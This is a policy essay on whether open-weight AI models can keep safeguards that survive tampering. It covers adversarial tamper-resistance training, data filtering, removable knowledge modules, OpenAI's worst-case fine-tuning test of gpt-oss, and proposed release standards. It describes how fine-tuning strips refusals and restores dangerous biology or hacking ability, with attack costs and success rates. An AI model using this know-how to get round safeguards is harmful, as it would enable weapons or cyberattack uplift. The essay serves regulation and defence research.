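The EU's code of practice calls for safeguards that are robust against fine-tuning. Ordinary refusal training isn't robust in this way, since experimenters have been cheaply removing it from one model after another since 2023. A regulator could go further and require any dangerous model to have a safeguard that still works after the weights are published, but developers could comply only if such safeguards exist. Researchers have tried to create them by training a model against simulated attacks, by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, and by confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete before release.

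None of these methods makes a safeguard permanent. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. A workable rule would therefore have to specify how much effort a safeguard must withstand.

### Training against simulated attacks

The most direct approach is to rehearse the attack during training, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has some safeguard, even a flimsy one. Each round of training then goes as follows:

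1. Copy the model and attack the copy by fine-tuning it on dangerous material for 64 steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights in response to a batch of text.
2. Check how well the attacked copy handles the dangerous subject.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would have achieved less, while keeping the model good at harmless subjects.

The main experiments repeated this for 750 rounds. In mathematical terms, the training searches for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

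$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack.
- $A_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attacks drawn from that set.
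- $D_{\text{TR}}$ is a collection of text on the dangerous subject. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is a number that is low when the attacked model still handles this text badly.
- $D_{\text{retain}}$ is a collection of harmless text. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model predicts this text well and processes it internally much as it did before.
- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ determine how much each goal counts. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues set the first to 3 or 4 and the second to 1.

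The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards uncertainty, so that the attacked model assigns equal probability to every possible next word. By the end of training, this blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

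Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. They tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, after the most successful attack |
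|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 68 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 38 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 36 |

The averages are much better than those of earlier methods, but they are misleading for biosecurity because an attacker needs only one method that works. Of the 26 attacks on that model, 18 left it at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50%, and the most effective one almost completely undid the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. This is a serious gap because such fine-tuning is cheap and popular, and Lermen and colleagues had already used it against Llama 2 in 2023.

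TAR also made the model worse at harmless subjects, lowering its score on general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few companies would accept such a loss voluntarily, and users would have a reason to choose a competitor's model.

A version of TAR that protects refusals instead of suppressing knowledge did less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still worked on the protected model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

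In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues found the method fragile, according to O'Brien and colleagues. This seems to be a common pattern. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best resist only several hundred steps. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on a developer's own tests of its safeguard.

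### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can quickly bring out knowledge that a model already has. If the model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes far more text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore argue that data filtering should be the first defence for open-weight models. They complain that researchers have mostly tried to adapt techniques developed for hosted models, which don't suit models that anyone can modify.

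The *Deep Ignorance* experiments filtered training data in two stages to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. This stage takes very little computation because the program only looks up words. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then reads the remaining documents and discards those it rates as dangerous. Running this small model took 0.83% as much computation as training the main one.

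O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the second filtering stage and discarded every document the word list flagged, 8–9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two biology tests, where the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

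The filtered models also resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these defences, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of dangerous biology. Many businesses fine-tune open-weight models for harmless purposes, so a safeguard that disappears when they do would be of little use.

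The attack's 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which might cost around $100 to rent. It used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can almost certainly afford thousands more. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material, because the documents and test questions in their attack had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. This is plausible for the first attacker, but that person could then share the material or the retrained model, so nobody else would have to pay.

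#### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker can also put relevant text in the prompt instead of changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. However, none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

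It is uncertain how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a search tool can find the dangerous information, the user could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. That is a good argument for simple facts, but a novice may not understand a virology paper and could ask a model to explain it. On the other hand, human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would also be poor at researching it. They know of no direct test of this in large models, which is an important gap because models now routinely search the web.

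#### Which harms filtering can address

Filtering training data is better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Researchers who removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request, whereas a technical procedure depends on details found in relatively few documents. Filtering therefore does little to prevent harassment, even if it works well against biological weapons.

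How well filtering works also depends on the details of the filter. Casper and colleagues report that filtering appeared ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, although developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to tell why. A developer may also discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous material out of the training data and also tried training models on deliberately false biology. The false documents added no meaningful protection, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Regulators should probably not ask developers to use this method.

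### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model more than 400 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-weight class. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot announced the limits as fear grew that autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much more common.

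Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still beat its predecessor at hacking by 48 percentage points. Without the removal the gain would have been 57.5 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

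One possible explanation is that the filtering came too late in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the differences in the later stages of training. If so, Moonshot removed material only from those stages, and the model kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering only the later stages is a much weaker intervention than filtering the data for the main training run, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

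The shared base can't explain all of the new model's ability, because Kimi K3 had the same base and scored only 33%. Most of the ability must have come from later training, even with the cyberattack material removed. Maier notes that this training included much more reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success) across hundreds of subjects. Most likely, the model improved at hacking largely because it improved at programming.

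Someone writing an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves on unusual inputs, run experiments and keep going after failures, much like an engineer tracking down an ordinary bug. Training data for the two tasks may be similar in content even though its purpose differs, so a filter that removed everything useful for hacking would also damage the programming skills that people want the model for. Filtering biology data would affect most users less. A programming assistant that knows nothing about how viruses spread through the air is just as good at programming, although it would be less useful to a virologist.

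A law could require what Moonshot did voluntarily. It would achieve only a modest reduction, which might be temporary because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on published accounts of real attacks and perhaps recover some of the missing 9.5 points. A law against publishing any model that can write working exploits would be much more effective, but it would in practice limit how good an open-weight model could be at programming.

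Moonshot's disclosure may be more useful than the reduction itself. The company reported the model's score with and without the removal, along with the previous model's score, so outsiders can see how much the safeguard achieved. A rule requiring every developer to report such comparisons would be easy to follow and would show which safeguards do almost nothing.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part

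Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A company that wanted to sell a complete model to laboratories and publish a safer one would therefore have to train two models. If there were several dangerous subjects, with different customers for each, it might have to train many.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way around this. Roland and Cubuktepe work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two of their co-authors work at Anthropic. Their method is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds small extra parts, or modules, to each layer of a model, one for each dangerous subject. Training then works like this:

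1. The developer labels the training data by subject, for example as general text, virology or nuclear physics.
2. When the model trains on virology, its main part and the virology module both run. The training always adjusts the module but adjusts the main part only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the virology ends up in the module.
3. When the model trains on general text, the main part learns as usual. Occasionally a randomly chosen module runs too, so that the main part learns to work with or without it.
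4. After training, the developer can switch off any module, or delete it before publishing the weights.

To measure how much knowledge this removes, Roland and colleagues compare the model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They use a number called the compute ratio:

$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell(M))}{L^{-1}(\ell(M_{\text{BL}}))}$$

Here $M$ is the model under test, $M_{\text{BL}}$ is the finished ordinary model, and $\ell$ is a model's average error in predicting text on a given subject. $L^{-1}$ converts an error into the point in training when the ordinary model reached that error. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the finished ordinary model on the subject, and 0.6 means it matches the ordinary model after 60% of its training.

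The first experiment used children's stories, with story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. Topics whose modules stayed on had an average ratio of 0.95, almost the same as the 0.96 for separately filtered models. For one topic that the researchers removed, the ratio fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Both figures are well above zero because a model can predict much of any text from general knowledge of language.

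Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers. The models had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. GRAM again removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, using a fifth of the training computation that five separate filtered models needed. The developer can switch each of the four modules on or off independently, so a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

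GRAM had its biggest advantage when the labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, which is closer to what a developer would face with billions of documents. Filtering then let through so much dangerous text that the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. They tentatively suggest that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

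An earlier version of the idea was much less efficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, found that it left the finished model with about the same level of error as a lightly filtered model 20% of the way through training. GRAM performed almost as well as the ordinary model on general text with the same amount of computation.

#### How far the results go

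Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that trains a finished model to forget. The effects of that method mostly disappeared. But the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, around 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

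Removal became more effective as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is encouraging, but the best open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models could help with an attack, and they don't know whether later stages of training would make the modules less separate from the rest of the model.

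This last uncertainty matters most for hacking. The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro probably got most of its hacking ability from practice at programming and other tasks. The experiments don't show that a module could contain a skill learned that way, and Roland and colleagues expect that closely entangled abilities may be impossible to separate by any method.

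Weight security normally stops mattering once a developer publishes a model, but a developer using GRAM would still have to protect any module it withheld. Switching a module back on restores the model's knowledge of the subject, so someone who stole a withheld virology module could presumably add it back to the published model. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had 49.2 million weights, about 6% of the total, so the file to steal would be much smaller than the whole model.

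Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, cited the research in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If GRAM works at full scale, it would weaken one objection to a filtering requirement, because a developer could publish a safer model and keep the complete version without paying for a second training run.

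### What a testable standard would need

A law requiring that safeguards "resist tampering" would be too vague to enforce, because every safeguard resists some but not all tampering. An evaluator would need to know what to measure, which attacks to try and when to stop. Several of the problems that Casper and colleagues listed as unsolved in 2026 make these questions harder to answer.

The standard would have to name a dangerous ability and a test for it. Multiple-choice questions are convenient but crude. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer got 46% right on the widely used biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that were easiest to guess, but even a perfect quiz wouldn't show whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The test would also need to measure harmless abilities. As Tamirisa and colleagues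 point out, a developer could make a model extremely tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless.

**How much effort the attacker may spend.** Researchers often count fine-tuning steps, but a step can involve any amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens. With four times as many passages per step, the attacker would get through the same text in a quarter of the steps, at roughly the same cost. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A legal limit should therefore cover money, time, data and expertise. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* calls for research on how much improvements in tamper resistance raise attackers' costs. Without that research, a regulator can't tell whether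 a better score makes an attack meaningfully harder.

Evaluators should judge a safeguard by the most successful attack, not the average. Under a limit of 40% on the biosecurity questions, TAR would have passed with its average of 35.2% but failed with its worst result of 68%. Most research has tested only fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by deleting some of a model's weights, compressing it or merging it with another model. Trying every combination would be too expensive, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which attacks an evaluator could safely skip. At a minimum, evaluators should be independent, choose attacks that the developer did not train against, and let the model consult outside documents.

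Attack methods keep improving after publication, so a model that barely passes today may be easy to break next year. The standard therefore needs a margin of safety.

Under a standard that met these conditions, an independent team might have, for example, three months and $100,000 to make the model as dangerous as it could, using any method and any public documents. The developer could publish the weights only if the resulting model gave novices no more practical help with a biological weapon than existing public models and search tools do. An evaluator could run this test, and a court could check whether the developer had passed.

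A model too weak to give serious help would pass without strong safeguards, as it would under the EU's code. For a more dangerous model, researchers have not yet demonstrated a safeguard that would withstand the whole test. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* failed against fine-tuning combined with supplied text, even with circuit breaking added. A developer might still pass if filtering had removed so much of the model's knowledge that supplied texts were little help in practice. Otherwise, it could comply only by withholding the weights.

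A more modest rule would require particular precautions instead of a guaranteed result. For example, a developer might have to filter its data for a defined list of biological subjects, let outsiders attack the model, and publish the cost of the cheapest attack that worked. Companies could do this with existing methods. Courts might eventually expect something similar even without a new statute. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers who make dangerous modifications too easy may already be failing to take reasonable care under American negligence law. That argument gets stronger as effective precautions become cheaper, and filtering already takes less than 1% of the training computation.

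Even this modest rule would do less against hacking. Evaluators could measure how well a published model writes exploits and how much it would cost to improve that ability, but developers have no known way to remove most of it without making the model a worse programmer. Until someone finds one, a regulator that considered a model's hacking ability too dangerous to publish would have to delay or restrict the release, or help defenders fix their software first.

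## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

A developer that can't make its safeguards permanent can still test how dangerous a model would be without them before releasing it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it was about to release. In July it delayed the release for more safety testing. Its researchers tried to make the most harmful version of the model they could. OpenAI judged that this version wasn't dangerous enough to stop the release, and it published the original weights in August. No law required the test, but lawmakers could require other developers to test what an attacker could make of a model before deciding whether to release it.

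### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can change. They instead imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. The attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a published one.

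The researchers then did what an attacker might do, using OpenAI's own best training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking, and let the model use a web browser. They never released these versions.

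Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level of danger in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the test: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

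### What the fine-tuning achieved

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
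|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

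On the written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' estimated score of 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from the browser. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had made extra training data for that skill.

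Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. After training on 264 practice challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error and no version beat o3. In five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes several connected steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, which more hacking practice did not fix.

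Repeated attempts might have made up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model could solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. Someone searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system probably could not.

The test also showed that one safeguard had done little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

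### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to criticise its methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. The review improved the test. For example, METR asked for extra checks on the published-protocols test, and OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated how well models did. It fixed the problem and reran every model.

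In its review, however, METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review METR's report before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it didn't change its conclusions.

METR's main unresolved complaint was about the definition of "High". It asked which scores would put a model at that level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders could therefore check much of how OpenAI tested the model, but not how close the model came to "High".

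### Was the decision sound?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues added that the release might make open models slightly more capable in biology, but not significantly so. OpenAI thus relied on both an absolute standard and the release's marginal risk.

The model probably passed the absolute standard only narrowly in biology. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned version did about as well as o3, which METR describes as close to OpenAI's threshold for High. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The decision to release gpt-oss was defensible, but a modest improvement in the next open-weight model could have led to the opposite decision.

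The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect: it may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but tested its open competitors mostly as published. But such comparisons have a common weakness. Each open release can raise the baseline for the next, so total risk can grow even if each model adds little. Wallace and colleagues themselves recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

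### If a later model fails

Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for new ways to stop people from training models for dangerous tasks, and for better defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks. Neither would necessarily be ready when a model failed the test.

A company has more options with a closed model. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical" in hacking, a level above High. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release. The developer of an open-weight model at that level would have to offer it as a closed service, retrain it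 without the dangerous ability if possible, or wait until defenders had caught up.

All three options are feasible, so a law could require a developer to withhold the weights of a model that failed the test. Opponents could object to this restriction, as they could to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but not on the grounds that compliance was impossible.

Astra also shows why a comparison with the best closed model can mislead. A score below o3's was reassuring in 2025 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. But Astra had already reached Critical, so a model that scored below it could still be dangerous. A legal test would need to measure models against a fixed level of danger, with a margin for error.

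### Better tools and later attackers

No developer can try every possible attack. The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Zhang quotes him in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis from Tsinghua University.

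Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their gpt-oss test used small training sets and simple tools, and that they did not try to restore the biology material OpenAI had removed. Each of these gaps could have made the model look safer than it was. But few criminals in 2025 had training methods as good as OpenAI's, so the test was probably a reasonable estimate of what most attackers could do at the time. It is a much less reliable guide to what attackers could do in 2027, when they may have better software and stronger models to generate training data.

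OpenAI's test did not cover some attackers. METR gives the example of people who modify a model that a biology start-up has already heavily retrained for its own purposes and published. OpenAI's imagined attacker had fewer resources than this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the broader objection that a safety evaluation applies to one specific model, so derivatives that would have failed can spread untested.

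This objection is strong against ordinary safety tests but weaker against worst-case ones. Özcan and colleagues reported that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with their safeguards removed appeared after its release. OpenAI had built and tested such a version before the release. Its developers could not foresee every derivative, but they could estimate how dangerous the obvious ones that were cheap to make would be.

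A law should therefore require a developer to state which dangers it tested, which methods it used, and how much money and skill it assumed an attacker would have. The thesis proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time, and choosing the attackers before the test starts. Otherwise, a developer could pass by assuming an attacker with little money or skill.

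The developer could also repeat the test as tools improve. If a published model then failed, the developer could at least warn defenders and hold its next model to a stricter standard.

### Releases without a published test

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what the model could do after someone tampered with it, and none of the ten mentioned a staged release. Some companies may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders had no way to check.

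Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a published safety evaluation, and independent researchers evaluated it afterwards. According to the Tsinghua thesis, it was the best model available at multi-step web search and browsing. OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved a model's performance on dangerous biology tasks, so Kimi K2.5's browsing ability was a good reason to test the model before releasing it.

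Independent evaluation after release can't affect the decision to publish, but it is still useful. It can warn companies that plan to build on a model, and it doesn't depend on the developer's own account. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a similar evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model by NIST, the US government's standards agency.

Other companies may also start building on a model quickly. By July 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by Mira Murati, had used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase of training its own open-weight model, Inkling (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)).

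Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that, before publishing Inkling, the company brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It found that the model gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models offered. At least as the company describes it, this test was less demanding than OpenAI's, because the fine-tuning removed refusals but did not also try to make the model better at dangerous subjects. Both tests would satisfy a law that required only "adversarial fine-tuning".

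### Tying openness to test results

A test is more useful if the developer has choices other than publishing the weights or keeping the model entirely closed. Özcan and colleagues proposed a tiered approach in 2025. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Tse and colleagues developed a more detailed version in November 2026. They call worst-case testing a necessary step before open-weight release and sort models into three zones.

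| Zone | Risk, including from modified versions | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring for reported problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved users or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

Thinking Machines proposes a similar path. A developer could first give selected defenders access through an API, then let vetted users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and later open a monitored service to the public. The developer would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Hosted fine-tuning is an especially useful intermediate step because it lets people adapt the model to their own needs before its weights are public.

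These proposals don't settle the hardest decision, which is when to move a model from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet specified what evidence this should require, and the yellow zone leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, so a company under commercial pressure could describe almost any model as ready. For a tiered system to work as law, a regulator would have to set the thresholds before testing began, and someone other than the developer would have to check the results. Also, if approved users in the yellow zone can download the weights, any one of those users can leak them and make the release public.

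CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, also proposes that developers test how well a model's safeguards resist removal before releasing it openly, and that companies running the model for others have duties too. The safeguard test would be a poor substitute for OpenAI's, because it wouldn't measure how dangerous the model is once its safeguards fail.

### What testing costs, and who can pay

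The attacker's budget is the best guide to the cost of such a test. Simulating someone who spends $1 million on computing could cost up to about $1 million, plus the salaries of specialists in biology, security and machine learning. The full $1 million would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 50% for a start-up that spent $2 million on training, an increase few start-ups could afford.

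Most small developers should need only the lighter check that Tse and colleagues propose for models well below the frontier. This check could measure a model's abilities with its refusals removed, and a developer would run the full test only if the results came close to a danger threshold. Testers can also stop early when more effort no longer raises scores. In the gpt-oss hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues tried several additional methods, and none improved scores by more than four percentage points.

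A small company that adapts another developer's model could often rely on that developer's test. If OpenAI has shown that $1 million of hostile fine-tuning does not make gpt-oss dangerous, a start-up that spends $20,000 adapting it for customer service has little reason to repeat the test. A company that spends much more, or trains the model on a dangerous subject the original test didn't cover, should run its own test.

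The EU's one-third rule leaves a gap because further training below the threshold could still go well beyond what the original developer tested. A rule based on the limits of the original test would close this gap if the developer had published those limits.

A small developer that builds a highly capable model may lack the money, specialists and data on dangerous subjects needed for a serious test, but its model would pose the same risk to the public as a large company's. Governments could pay for shared testing facilities or let several developers use the same independent team. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends that researchers record both how burdensome each evaluation is and how much it reveals, so that a regulator can choose the least burdensome of equally effective evaluations. If even the cheapest adequate test is too expensive,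 the developer can offer the model through a monitored service until someone pays for the test.

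## The release of Kimi K3 and the dispute over banning open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI offered its new model, Kimi K3, through its own service eleven days before it planned to publish the weights. During those eleven days, British and American evaluators tested the model, officials in Washington discussed barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and much of the technology industry signed a letter against restrictions. Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

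### The announcement and the talk of a ban

On July 16, Moonshot announced K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but reported that it consistently beat the other models in its tests. Customers could use K3 immediately through Moonshot's apps and API, and the company promised to release the weights by July 27.

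Four days later, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to keep American companies away from such models. In 2025 officials had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have blocked American access without a licence. They had also considered a public warning, supply-chain rules, and an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

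In July 2026 the options also included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

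Officials wanted to preserve America's lead and prevent a crippling cyberattack. A ban could punish Moonshot and protect American companies' sales without preventing any attacks, so it matters how much K3 could help an attacker.

### What the British and American evaluators found

On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two tests.

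Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. An early milestone is making the program crash. Later ones are reading and changing memory that should be off limits, and controlling which instructions the program runs next. The final one is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

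The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The institutes compared K3 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026, and with the leading American closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American models' average on ExploitBench.

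| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
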